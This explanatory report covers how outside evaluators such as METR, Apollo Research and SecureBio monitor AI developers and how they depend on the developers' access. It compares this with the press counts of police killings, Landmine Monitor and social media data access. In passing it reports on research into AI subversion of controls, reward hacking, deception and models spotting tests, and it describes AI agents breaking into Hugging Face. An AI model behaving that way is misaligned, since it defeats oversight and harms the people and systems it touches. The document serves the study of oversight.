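# Independent monitoring of AI systems and its dependence on the developers' cooperation

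## Who watches AI developers from outside, and what they need from them

Independent monitors of AI are organisations outside government and the AI companies that test what AI systems can do, record what goes wrong and examine how companies manage risk. The field is young and small. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, estimated in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Monitors can do part of their work with what anyone can see or buy. For the rest they depend on the developer, the company that trains the models, because it controls access to unreleased models, their training records and the staff who built them. This dependence raises the question of whether monitors can publish findings that a developer would rather keep private.

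By November 2026, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, had examined internal data at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and interviewed its researchers to learn how far AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. The companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), opens with a notice about passages removed before publication at Anthropic's request. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, but the redactions covered most of the evidence it found most informative.

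Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote "We redacted a lot" in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that publishing the causes of Anthropic's speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. The public therefore received METR's conclusions without most of the means of checking them. The study was also not a severe test of METR's freedom, since Anthropic had invited it and McCandlish said that many of its conclusions matched his own.

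### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were frontier models in the autumn of 2026. Developers often use a new model inside the company before the public knows about it, a practice called internal deployment. The most capable model in existence may therefore be one that no outsider can access.

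An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. For example, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical laboratory work with viruses, mostly about why an experiment has failed. SecureBio compares a model's score with those of human specialists. Evaluators can also converse freely with a model, or give it a computer and a task and watch how it works.

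In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) require that independent evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and results and can communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or the equipment supplier. The evaluators must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and their institution must last long enough to keep doing so. An organisation can meet one condition and fail another, for instance if it can publish whatever it likes but relies on computing credits that the supplier can cancel.

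An audit is a check of a developer's practices or claims against a stated standard, using non-public information. Unlike "evaluation", the term implies that a standard exists and that somebody has made a claim definite enough to pass or fail. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science does not yet justify talk of "auditing" and "verifying". She wrote that companies do not make standardised claims about safety that an outsider could cleanly verify or refute, and that researchers have no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control.

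An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. The best-known case of 2026 is the July attack in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When California sued OpenAI that November, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That count comes from one party in a lawsuit, and totals vary with the definition of an incident.

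### Kinds of outside monitor

Outside monitors differ most in what they produce. METR and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the technology, measure capability. METR is best known for the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Much capability measurement can be done on products that anyone can use. For example, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of public models on the skills that matter in AI research.

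Even here, the developer is usually involved. METR lists 22 assessments from March 2023 to September 2026 and marks each either "Partnership" or "No company involvement". The "Partnership" label doesn't specify how much a company contributed, and in some cases it may have been little. Only three assessments are marked "No company involvement", and all three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, which had released the models' weights (the numbers a model consists of) for anyone to download and run.

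Apollo Research and Transluce test behaviour: what a model tends to do when it has the choice. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the concern is subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the controls on itself or the training of its successors. Apollo planned to look for it in four places at OpenAI:

- in training, which might reward subversion;
- in evaluations, which might bring it out;
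- in the company's internal use of its models, where it might already have happened;
- in the models' written reasoning, where a reader might or might not be able to detect it.

An outsider with only black-box access, meaning the ability to send a model inputs and read its outputs, could attempt part of the second task and very little of the others. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a related plan to check how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend).

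Some monitors specialize in one kind of harm. SecureBio, for example, tests whether a model could help someone misuse biology. From 2 to 9 April 2026, it had access to two unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with the filter that normally blocks hazardous biological content turned off. Three of its biologists spent about 22 hours talking with these versions, in addition to the written tests. A paying customer could not have repeated this work, because only OpenAI could provide the unreleased versions and turn off the filter.

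Two further kinds of monitor work largely from public material. The AI Incident Database gathers reports of harm, many of them from the press, and groups them by event. This requires nobody's permission, but the database misses events that no one outside the company hears about. Scorecards, such as the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, grade companies on their safety practices, using the companies' published policies as a main source. METR has compared the common elements of twelve published safety policies without grading the companies.

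These organisations are separate from a developer's own testers, who see far more than outsiders do and answer to the company. Developers usually publish some test results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model, but NPR found that there can be few details of how the testers reached those results. The distinction between outside and in-house testers is not always clear. In November 2026 Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, began an assessment at OpenAI that is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that this looked a lot like contract work, although Goodfire will also publish findings.

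The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government institutes that also test frontier models. As part of the state, they can reach officials in a way that a nonprofit cannot. They also work with the outside monitors. METR, for example, is a partner of AISI and receives some of its funding from the institute.

Being a state body does not guarantee control over a test either. Adan and colleagues coded the roles of ten government institutes in three joint testing exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute labelled data in the earlier work and later designed tasks on fraud and impersonation, but the published record contains no case of it running a model. The study distinguishes authority over a test's design from authority over the computers, data, money and model access the test needs. Among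 the twelve African evaluation projects it also examined, those with authority over only the design were at most partly independent. The same distinction applies to a nonprofit that writes its own tests but runs them on a model the developer can withdraw.

### METR's early pilots

METR began working with the developers in early 2023, when it was still a team within the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The team tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI supplied several early versions of GPT-4 but not the final one, and it did not let ARC fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task). The released version could handle longer inputs and was better at solving problems, and weaknesses in these areas had been among the earlier versions' limitations in ARC's tests. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that ARC would have to test the final model and do its own fine-tuning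 before anyone could reliably judge the risk.

ARC's team worked under a non-disclosure agreement. It had neither the right nor the duty to report its findings to anyone outside the companies, and no one had formally agreed that the findings would affect the decision to release.

Many people nevertheless came to think of METR as the industry's auditor, a description METR later rejected. It wrote that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, and that the exercises had been informal pilots or research collaborations that provided no meaningful oversight. METR's staff worried in particular that people believed it officially monitored every leading company and would raise the alarm if it saw something bad. They said METR's first priority was the science of evaluation, meaning test procedures that a government, a company or another nonprofit could use. They also thought the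 companies' reluctance to share access and information was a bigger obstacle than any shortage of capacity or expertise at METR.

By October 2026, six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to Anthropic's internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

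### Six parts of monitoring

Any outside monitor may lack much the same things that ARC lacked in 2023. A monitor has to define what to look for, obtain evidence, measure, publish, be paid and be heard. The developer can withhold something the monitor needs for each of these.

Defining means deciding what counts as a dangerous capability or an incident, and a developer can hinder this by not making any claim precise enough to check. METR could tell the public in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a threshold because Anthropic had set one. It could not have reported this about a company that had promised only to be careful.

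A developer can withhold evidence from outside monitors by refusing access to the model itself, the records of its training and internal use, or conversations with staff. Practice on this has changed quickly. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. A company can also grant access but keep some control over it, as OpenAI did with the evaluators it admitted in November 2026. In many cases OpenAI approves the team members and chooses which employees they may talk to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

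Outside evaluators need time and computing power, and a developer can limit both. Before the release of Astra, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with the model. SecureBio narrowed the scope of its assessment and got four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing organisation, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

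Even with more time and full access to a developer's systems, outside evaluators would still struggle to learn how a model behaves when it isn't being tested. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, pointed out how hard it is to predict from a test what a model will do in any other setting. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has warned that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and that evaluators are losing the ability to see how a model acts when it believes no one is watching.

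A developer can withhold consent to publish a finding or the evidence behind it. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. This is a real difficulty, because the facts a company guards most closely can also bear on how dangerous its models are. Anthropic's answer, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is to show evaluators what it cannot show the public and have them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. Where the evidence is then left out, Cotra's objection applies that a field relying on opaque judgement cannot develop safety standards. Readers must then take the evaluator's word, so their trust depends mostly on the evaluator's independence.

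METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it uses a significant number of free tokens, the units in which companies meter the use of their models. A developer can withhold free tokens as easily as it can withhold a fee.

Outside monitors need someone with the power to act to take notice of their findings, but a developer can refuse to commit to changing its plans in response. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary pledge at the White House to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms to the people who assess them. He thinks this would change only if the law required evaluations and specified how extensive they must be.

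## How a count made outside government becomes a government's problem

Organisations without legal powers have sometimes moved governments to act by counting what officials had neglected to count. In 2015 two newspapers counted the people killed by American police. The FBI's own figure was less than half as high, and the bureau promised to rebuild its statistics. Since 1999 a coalition of campaigners has tracked how well states comply with a treaty against landmines. Neither the newspapers nor the coalition needed the consent of the police forces or governments they monitored.

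The process usually runs like this:

1. Someone defines a category clearly enough that two people looking at the same event would classify it in the same way.
2. They collect cases from whatever sources they can reach.
3. They publish a total that readers can compare with another year, another place or an official figure.
4. The press repeats the total, often without the definition.
5. Reporters and legislators ask the responsible official about it, and the official needs an answer.
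6. The government adopts the count, replaces it with its own or disputes it.

*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, John Kingdon's 1984 study of health and transport policy in Washington, explains why a number can influence officials. Governments tolerate many bad conditions, and in Kingdon's terms a condition becomes a problem once people believe government should do something about it. Officials use indicators, such as figures for road deaths or hospital costs, to judge how large a condition is and whether it is changing. A disaster or scandal can also draw their attention, but Kingdon thought a single event rarely keeps it unless something else, such as an indicator, shows a wider pattern.

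Kingdon also argued that reform needs a workable proposal and favourable politics at the same time. A count provides neither, so it should change what officials discuss more easily than what they do.

*Indicators as a Technology of Global Governance*, a 2012 article by Kevin Davis, Benedict Kingsbury and Sally Engle Merry, examines the people who produce indicators. It defines an indicator as a named, ranked set of data that simplifies a complex phenomenon so that users can compare and judge the performance of countries, companies or other units. Whoever designs an indicator also chooses the standard of good performance, and may not have to answer to an electorate or court for that choice.

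People also change their behaviour when someone measures it. Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder found in *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) that American law schools altered their budgets, admissions and job reporting to climb a magazine's ranking. Some moved applicants with weak test scores into part-time programmes, which the magazine left out of its calculation. Others temporarily hired their own unemployed graduates to raise their employment rate. The schools supplied much of the data themselves, which made these tricks easier.

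### Counting police killings without the police

A journalist had already persuaded Congress to take up deaths in custody once. In the 1990s Mike Masterson wrote a series of newspaper stories complaining that nobody, including the federal government, was counting these deaths. He took copies to lawmakers in Washington, according to The Marshall Project (2025). Congress passed the Death in Custody Reporting Act in 2000, and The Appeal reports that its co-sponsor, Asa Hutchinson, credited Masterson's reporting on the House floor.

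Prisons and jails began sending death reports to the Bureau of Justice Statistics, the Justice Department's statistical agency. The new system worked badly for deaths during arrest, for which it depended on nearly 18,000 police agencies. The Act expired in 2006, but the bureau kept collecting reports. A Bureau of Justice Statistics (2015) assessment concluded that its programme had recorded at best 49% of killings by police.

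The FBI's separate record also relied on voluntary reports, and it was missing some entire states. After the deaths of Michael Brown, Eric Garner, Tamir Rice and others in 2014 and 2015, the country intensely debated police violence without a reliable total of killings by police. The Washington Post and the Guardian each began a national count in 2015.

The Washington Post counted only people whom an officer shot dead in the line of duty. The Guardian's project, The Counted, also included deaths from Tasers and other causes, as *Journalism.co.uk* reported in *New Guardian US database tracks deaths caused by police*. The Post's narrower definition kept its cases uniform, but it later excluded George Floyd, who was not shot. His death under a Minneapolis officer's knee in 2020 set off worldwide protests.

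Reason's *Cop Killers* (2016) reports that the Post counted 983 fatal police shootings in 2015 and the Guardian counted 1,136 deaths of all kinds, while the FBI recorded about 400 a year. The Nation's *How Many People Are Killed by Police?* reported that the Guardian had found 464 deaths in the first five months of 2015, more than the 461 "justifiable homicides" the FBI had counted in all of 2013.

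Neither newspaper had to ask a police department for its records. The Post's reporters searched local news, police websites and social media, and monitored two independent databases, Killed by Police and Fatal Encounters. The Guardian's team started with data from the same two databases and then worked out how to confirm the cases, as its members explained in Knight Lab's *An inside look at The Guardian's effort to document deaths* (2015). The Post later required at least two sources for each record and an editor's approval before publication.

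This method works because a death is hard to hide, but the circumstances are harder to establish. Campaign Zero, which launched its own database, Mapping Police Violence, in 2015, warns that early accounts often come only from the police and that witnesses' versions take longer to emerge. In its *U.S. Police Violence in 2025* (2026), public reporting named an officer in only about 30% of killings. An outsider could therefore count the deaths without help but still depended on the police, or on someone who could compel them, to learn who had fired.

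### The FBI's response

In October 2015 James Comey, then the FBI's director, told a meeting of politicians and law enforcement officials that the lack of government data was "embarrassing and ridiculous". He said it was "unacceptable" that two newspapers, one of them British, were becoming the lead source on violent encounters between police and civilians. *FBI Head Calls Lack of Data on Police Shootings 'Embarrassing'* (Berenson, 2015) reports that Comey cited the Post's tally of 758 people shot dead by police so far that year. The FBI was responsible for national crime statistics, but it had no adequate count of its own for him to use.

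Two months later the FBI announced that it would replace its system by 2017. The new one would cover any incident in which an officer caused death or serious injury, including with stun guns, pepper spray or fists. "We are responding to a real human outcry," said Stephen Morris, an assistant director (*The FBI Has a New Plan to Track Police Shootings*, Route Fifty, 2015).

The newspapers probably did not cause this change alone. In February 2015, months before the Guardian published its count, Comey complained to students at Georgetown University that he couldn't say how many people police had shot, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Why the government has so little data on police violence* noted. The killings had also set off street protests. The newspapers added proof that a small team could produce the figure, which removed the excuse that it was too hard.

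The FBI's new collection still relied on police agencies to volunteer their data. It began in 2019, two years late. By August 2020 only 5,030 of 18,514 agencies had contributed data for that year, covering 42% of officers, according to The Hill. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, then warned that the FBI might never publish the data. The programme had reached 57% of officers and needed to cover 60% by the end of 2022, The Daily Beast reported.

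Participation did improve. In 2025, 12,035 of 19,277 agencies took part, covering 78% of officers, according to USAFacts' *What FBI data says about law enforcement use-of-force*. But the FBI will not release total incident counts when coverage is below 80%. USAFacts writes that coverage has never met this threshold, although it also gives the 2024 figure as 80%; rounding, or a further condition on missing answers, may explain the difference. The FBI does publish proportions, so a reader can learn that about 30% of the reported incidents ended in a death, but not how many incidents there were.

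Officials can also use the absence of official data to question what others have found. In October 2016 Comey disputed the idea that biased officers were killing black men "at epidemic rates". He told police chiefs that Americans did not know whether the numbers were going up or down "because we have no idea of these things" (The Washington Times, 2016). Comey was right that nearly two years of newspaper data could not establish a long trend. But the Post and the Guardian had recorded the race of the dead throughout that period, so the public had more than videos to rely on.

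Meanwhile the Post used its count to check the FBI's data. Its reporters matched their cases to federal records to see which departments had failed to report, and found that the FBI had recorded only a third of police departments' fatal shootings in 2021.

The Bureau of Justice Statistics went furthest in adopting the newspapers' method. It searched media reports for June to August 2015 and found 379 possible arrest-related deaths, then asked police agencies and medical examiners to confirm them and add any it had missed. The preliminary total rose to 425. Arrest-related deaths include suicides, accidents and natural deaths during an arrest, as well as killings by police. The bureau concluded in *BJS Releases Arrest-Related Deaths Program* that open sources alone identify most of the killings, which were what the newspapers counted, and that surveys of agencies help mainly with the other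 deaths.

### Estimating the deaths that every list misses

Even a careful list omits some deaths, but two incomplete lists can give an estimate of the total. Biologists use the method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. For lists of deaths, the formula is:

N = n1 × n2 / m

Here n1 and n2 are the numbers of deaths on each list, m is the number on both, and N is the estimated total.

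Suppose police kill 1,000 people in a year. List A has 600 of them, list B has 500, and 300 are on both. List A contains 300 of the 500 deaths on list B, or 60%. If it also contains 60% of all deaths, the total is 600 / 0.6 = 1,000. The two lists together name 800 different people, so 200 are missing from both.

The calculation assumes that a death on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Suppose the team behind list B copies from list A 100 names that it had missed. List B grows to 600 names and the overlap to 400, so the formula gives 600 × 600 / 400 = 900, although police have still killed 1,000 people. The estimate falls because copying lengthened list B by a fifth but increased the overlap by a third, which makes the lists look more complete than they are.

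Two teams can miss the same killings without copying from each other. If both depend on newspapers, a killing with heavy coverage will probably reach both lists, and one that no newspaper reported will reach neither. The Guardian and the Post both drew on the press and on the same two databases, so close agreement between their lists would not show that they had found nearly every killing.

Federal statisticians applied the method to the government's own lists in the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Assessment of Coverage in the Arrest-Related Deaths Program* (2015). They estimated that the bureau's programme had captured about 49% of killings by police in the years studied, and the FBI's record 46%. If the lists were independent, the share missing from both was 51% × 54%, or about 28%, which matches the published figure. If departments that reported to one programme also tended to report to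 the other, the true share missing from both was larger.

A private count can also look more complete than it is when it is compared with an official estimate that uses the same sources. Mapping Police Violence, a project of the data scientist Samuel Sinyangwe, claims to capture 92% of killings by police. It found 1,100 deaths between June 2015 and May 2016, compared with a federal estimate of about 1,200. But federal statisticians built their estimate largely from media reports, so we can learn little from the comparison about deaths the media never covered.

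Death certificates are another official source. *Fatal police violence by race and state in the USA, 1980-2019* (2021) compared the government's certificate data with three private databases, including the Guardian's, and used the differences to correct the official figures. It estimated that police violence caused about 30,800 deaths over roughly four decades, and that the certificates missed about 17,100 of them, more than half. For the early decades, before the private databases existed, the estimate depends on the assumption that certificates were similarly unreliable.

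### The private counts today

Most of the outside counts have since ended. The Guardian's ran for two years, and Fatal Encounters stopped at the end of 2021. The Post stopped counting at the end of 2024, after recording at least 10,429 fatal shootings in a decade. The FBI has published no total to replace them. Stateline's *Fatal police violence may have declined for the first time in years* reported in 2026 that the public still relied on independent efforts because the federal government had no comprehensive database.

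Two of those efforts now use the name Mapping Police Violence, and their totals differ. Campaign Zero counted 1,314 killings in 2025, down from 1,383 in 2024. The other project, which also publishes the Police Data Archive's *2025 Police Violence Report*, counted 1,201, down from 1,271.

The two counts disagree less than their totals suggest. Campaign Zero attributes 87% of its deaths to gunfire, and the rival count attributes about 95% to shootings, which is roughly 1,140 people in each case. Much of the gap between the totals probably exists because Campaign Zero includes accidental strikes by police vehicles, while its rival includes only intentional ones. Both counts fell by about 5% in a year. Either series can show whether killings are rising, but comparing one project's 2024 total with the other's for 2025 would be misleading.

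The press does not always report such details. The headline of Davis Vanguard's *Mapping Police Violence* (2026) calls 2025 the deadliest year since 2013, but the article gives a higher figure for 2024.

### How campaigners came to monitor the landmine treaty

The American newspapers compared their counts with an official record that police did not have to contribute to. Landmine Monitor had an easier start because the states it monitored had promised to report.

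The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines. It gives each member state four years to destroy its stockpile and ten years to clear its mined land, although it can ask for more time to clear the land. Article 7 requires members to report every year on the mines they hold, the areas they know or suspect to be mined, and their progress in destroying the stockpiles and clearing the land. The treaty set up no permanent inspectorate. Members can ask one another to clarify a suspected breach and can vote to send a fact-finding mission, but governments have diplomatic reasons to avoid accusing one another.

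The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, the coalition of nonprofits that had pressed for the treaty, decided in 1998 to do the monitoring itself. It recruited researchers in many of the affected countries, and Human Rights Watch and four other organisations coordinated the work. Its first report ran to more than 1,000 pages. The coalition presented it in May 1999 in Mozambique, at the first meeting of the treaty's members, with officials from the governments under scrutiny in the room.

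Landmine Monitor's researchers compare each state's declaration with other evidence, such as interviews with officials, records from mine-clearance teams, hospital data, press reports and visits to affected areas. A declaration gives them a specific claim to check. If a government reports that it has destroyed its stockpile and mines from it later turn up, they can point to the contradiction. Failing to submit a declaration is itself a breach, and the Monitor can list the countries that have not submitted one.

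The yearly comparison also exposes behaviour that a single report would not. The treaty lets a state keep the minimum number of mines "absolutely necessary" for training in detection and clearance. Landmine Monitor publishes how many each state retains, so readers can see which governments keep thousands of mines year after year without using any for training. Landmine Monitor does not need access to the training grounds, because the governments supply the numbers themselves.

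In Yemen, a treaty duty to respond made field evidence harder for the government to ignore. In 2013 journalists and Human Rights Watch reported that government forces had laid mines north-east of the capital, Sana'a, during the 2011 uprising. Yemen had joined the Mine Ban Treaty, so the International Campaign to Ban Landmines could press it to explain itself to the other members. That November the prime minister's office acknowledged a violation.

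Landmine Monitor also covers countries that never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, including the United States, Russia and China. Its researchers can record mine use there, but those governments do not have to submit annual declarations to the treaty's members. Members can also leave. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice of withdrawal in 2025, citing the threat from Russia. A monitor can document a withdrawal but cannot prevent it, and once a state has left, the monitor loses the declarations that made its work easier.

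### When an outside count has influence

Both cases concern countable events. A death or a mine explosion has a date and a place, and a second researcher can check whether it happened. Many harms are less distinct. Two observers may disagree about whether a police stop was harassment, and people who maintain AI incident databases have trouble deciding where one incident ends and another begins. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child abuse images online, has an easier task with AI-generated images because the law already defines most of what it looks for.

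The monitor also needs sources that the party it watches doesn't control. The newspapers had local reporters, relatives and medical examiners, and Landmine Monitor had clearance teams and hospitals. But these sources can fail. Campaign Zero finds most of its cases through news alerts and calls local journalism the foundation of its project. If local newspapers close, its total could fall even if police kill as many people as before.

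A definition has to stay the same long enough to show a trend, which is hard when its maintainers learn better ways to classify events. In July 2026 Campaign Zero replaced its measure of the threat an officer faced, which it had taken over from the Post. It kept the old measure for earlier deaths and applied the new one only to later records. This avoids mixing the two, but a researcher cannot follow either measure across the whole period.

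Finally, some official must have a duty to respond. Comey could not plausibly tell reporters that he wasn't responsible for national crime statistics. But he had no power to make 18,000 police agencies report, and the FBI's collection has suffered from this ever since. The landmine treaty, by contrast, placed the duty on the governments that held the information. A count has more effect when it reaches someone who is responsible for the problem and can obtain the missing facts.

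One objection to all such work is that counting narrows a problem to what can be counted. Merry made this case in her 2016 book *The Seductions of Quantification*, which examines measures of violence against women, human trafficking and human rights. She argued that figures appear objective although they rest on judgements readers cannot see, and that they draw attention to whatever is easiest to measure. A count of fatal shootings leaves out people whom police wound or frighten, and gives readers little information about why an encounter turned violent.

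The Spectator Australia's *The Washington Post ends toxic narrative that cops are hunting black men* (2025) made a hostile version of this objection, claiming that the Post had presented shootings without context or any breakdown of the circumstances. The database in fact recorded more than a dozen details of each killing, including the circumstances and whether the person was armed. A better criticism is that readers mostly saw the total.

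A narrow count can also make a change look like an improvement when it isn't. If officers used Tasers in place of guns and the same number of people died, the Post's figure would fall. Campaign Zero reported that gunfire caused a slightly smaller share of deaths in 2025 and Tasers a slightly larger share, but it cautions that the gunfire change was not statistically significant.

The narrow count still replaced a worse one, and it led officials to collect data on more kinds of harm. After two newspapers had counted deaths, the FBI designed a data collection that also covered serious injuries. Outsiders can also broaden what they count, provided they keep the old series intact. Police pursuits kill an estimated 300 people a year, and most of these deaths fall outside both versions of Mapping Police Violence. Campaign Zero has begun to track fatal pursuits in a separate dataset, which keeps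 its main count comparable with earlier years.

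## What happened when social media companies controlled researchers' data

Newspapers could count police killings from public sources, but public sources don't record what Facebook shows its users. Every user sees a different feed, and only the company has a record of them all. For years, academics who wanted to study the effects of social media depended on data and tools that the companies chose to give them. The European Union has since given researchers a legal right to some of this data.

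### Half the users missing

In 2018 Facebook (now Meta) agreed to share data with academics through a body called Social Science One. The company was under pressure over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the personal data of millions of Facebook users. Researchers then waited almost two years for the data, as Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) recount in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*.

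The dataset covered every web address that users had shared publicly at least 100 times since January 2017. It gave the number of views, clicks, shares and reactions for each address, broken down by users' age, gender, country and political leaning. According to the addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Facebook announced in September 2021 that it had accidentally left out Americans with no detectable political leaning, roughly half of its US users. The remaining users were more political than average, so a study using the data could easily have overestimated how much political news Americans saw.

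Researchers had worked with the faulty data for about two years, The Independent reported. Facebook apologised and blamed a "technical error", according to Engadget, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that it was deliberate. But the researchers had almost nothing to check the data against. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed the discrepancy only after Facebook published a separate report on its most viewed content. The correction also depended on Facebook. One team that had just published a paper using the data accepted an invitation from the company's academic partnership staff to find out how far the error affected its results.

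### Facebook's action against the Ad Observatory

The Ad Observatory, a project at New York University, tried to avoid this dependence by collecting data from users. Volunteers installed a browser extension, Ad Observer, that copied the adverts Facebook showed them. The researchers used the copies to study how the company targeted political advertising.

On 3 August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts and their access to the platform. According to Rappler's *Facebook disables New York University accounts studying political ads on platform* (2021), Facebook said that the extension evaded its detection systems and collected usernames and links to profiles, in breach of its terms of service. ITPro's *FTC scolds Facebook for citing it in researcher ban*, however, reported that the extension read only what was inside the frame of each advert and collected no other details about users.

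The volunteers had consented, but they couldn't consent for other people whose names might appear on their screens. Facebook had reason to be careful, because Cambridge Analytica had obtained users' data through an academic's app. Senators asked the company what evidence it had that the Ad Observatory had exposed information about anyone who hadn't consented (Office of Senator Warner, 2021).

Facebook also said that it was acting in line with a privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Two days later Samuel Levine, head of the agency's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest, and that he hoped the company was not using privacy as a pretext (*Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*, Levine, 2021). Columbia Journalism Review reported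 that Facebook then revised its explanation, saying that the settlement required it to run a privacy programme and that the researchers had breached that programme.

### The end of free access to Twitter and CrowdTangle

Many researchers relied on Twitter's programming interface, which let their software download large numbers of public posts. In 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company ended free access. Musk renamed the platform X later that year. Marsh and Seiling (2026) report in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that comparable access later cost at least $5,000 a month. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that X told some researchers to delete all the data they already had or pay $42,000 a month. Anyone who deleted their data could no longer recheck their earlier findings.

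Researchers can also scrape public posts, which means copying them from web pages automatically. But X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had used scraped data to report a rise in hate speech after Musk's takeover. Bak-Coleman and colleagues warn that researchers who use both scraping and the company's interface may hesitate to publish findings from scraped data for fear of losing access to the interface.

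In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that let journalists and academics search public posts on Facebook and Instagram and see which were spreading. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, adds some information, such as view counts. However, researchers have to apply for access and do much of their analysis inside a controlled system, and most commercial newsrooms are not eligible.

### The 2020 election studies

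Meta's most ambitious collaboration allowed academics to run experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US presidential election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the outside team, whose members already had ties to Social Science One. They planned 17 papers.

The academics proposed the questions and the study designs. Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and it could not censor findings, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. The academic lead authors had the final say over the text.

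Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was the project's independent observer and attended more than 500 hours of meetings. He described them to Justin Hendrix (2023) in the interview *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Some academics had wanted to invent new features and test whether they reduced polarisation, but Meta would not allow it. The team could therefore learn what happened when Facebook removed an existing feature, but not whether a better design was possible.

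Meta paid for the studies, but the academics took no money from it. "It was crucial to our independence," Tucker told the reporter Kurt Wagner (2020). This decision limited their access to data. Academics who work with social media companies often become temporary employees, which lets them handle raw data. The election team refused to, so Meta's staff kept the data on individual users, and the academics checked the code or watched analyses on a shared screen. Michael Wagner doubted that researchers at poorer institutions could afford to work without the company's money.

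Several of the academics told Columbia Journalism Review that Meta had supplied virtually all the data they requested. Wagner agreed, with one revealing exception. Researchers working on one paper asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data after all, since another paper in the project had a different kind. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. Outside researchers may therefore never request useful data because they don't know it exists.

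The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of consenting users a feed with the newest posts first instead of one ranked by Meta's algorithm. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content but, on Facebook, less abusive language. Their political attitudes did not measurably change. In another of the team's experiments, removing reshared posts from users' feeds reduced their political knowledge but not their polarisation. Later, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reported that removing political adverts for six weeks had no detectable effect on polarisation, knowledge or turnout.

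These results provide little evidence about effects that build up over years. Wagner added that researchers are probably least likely to see polarisation fall during an election campaign.

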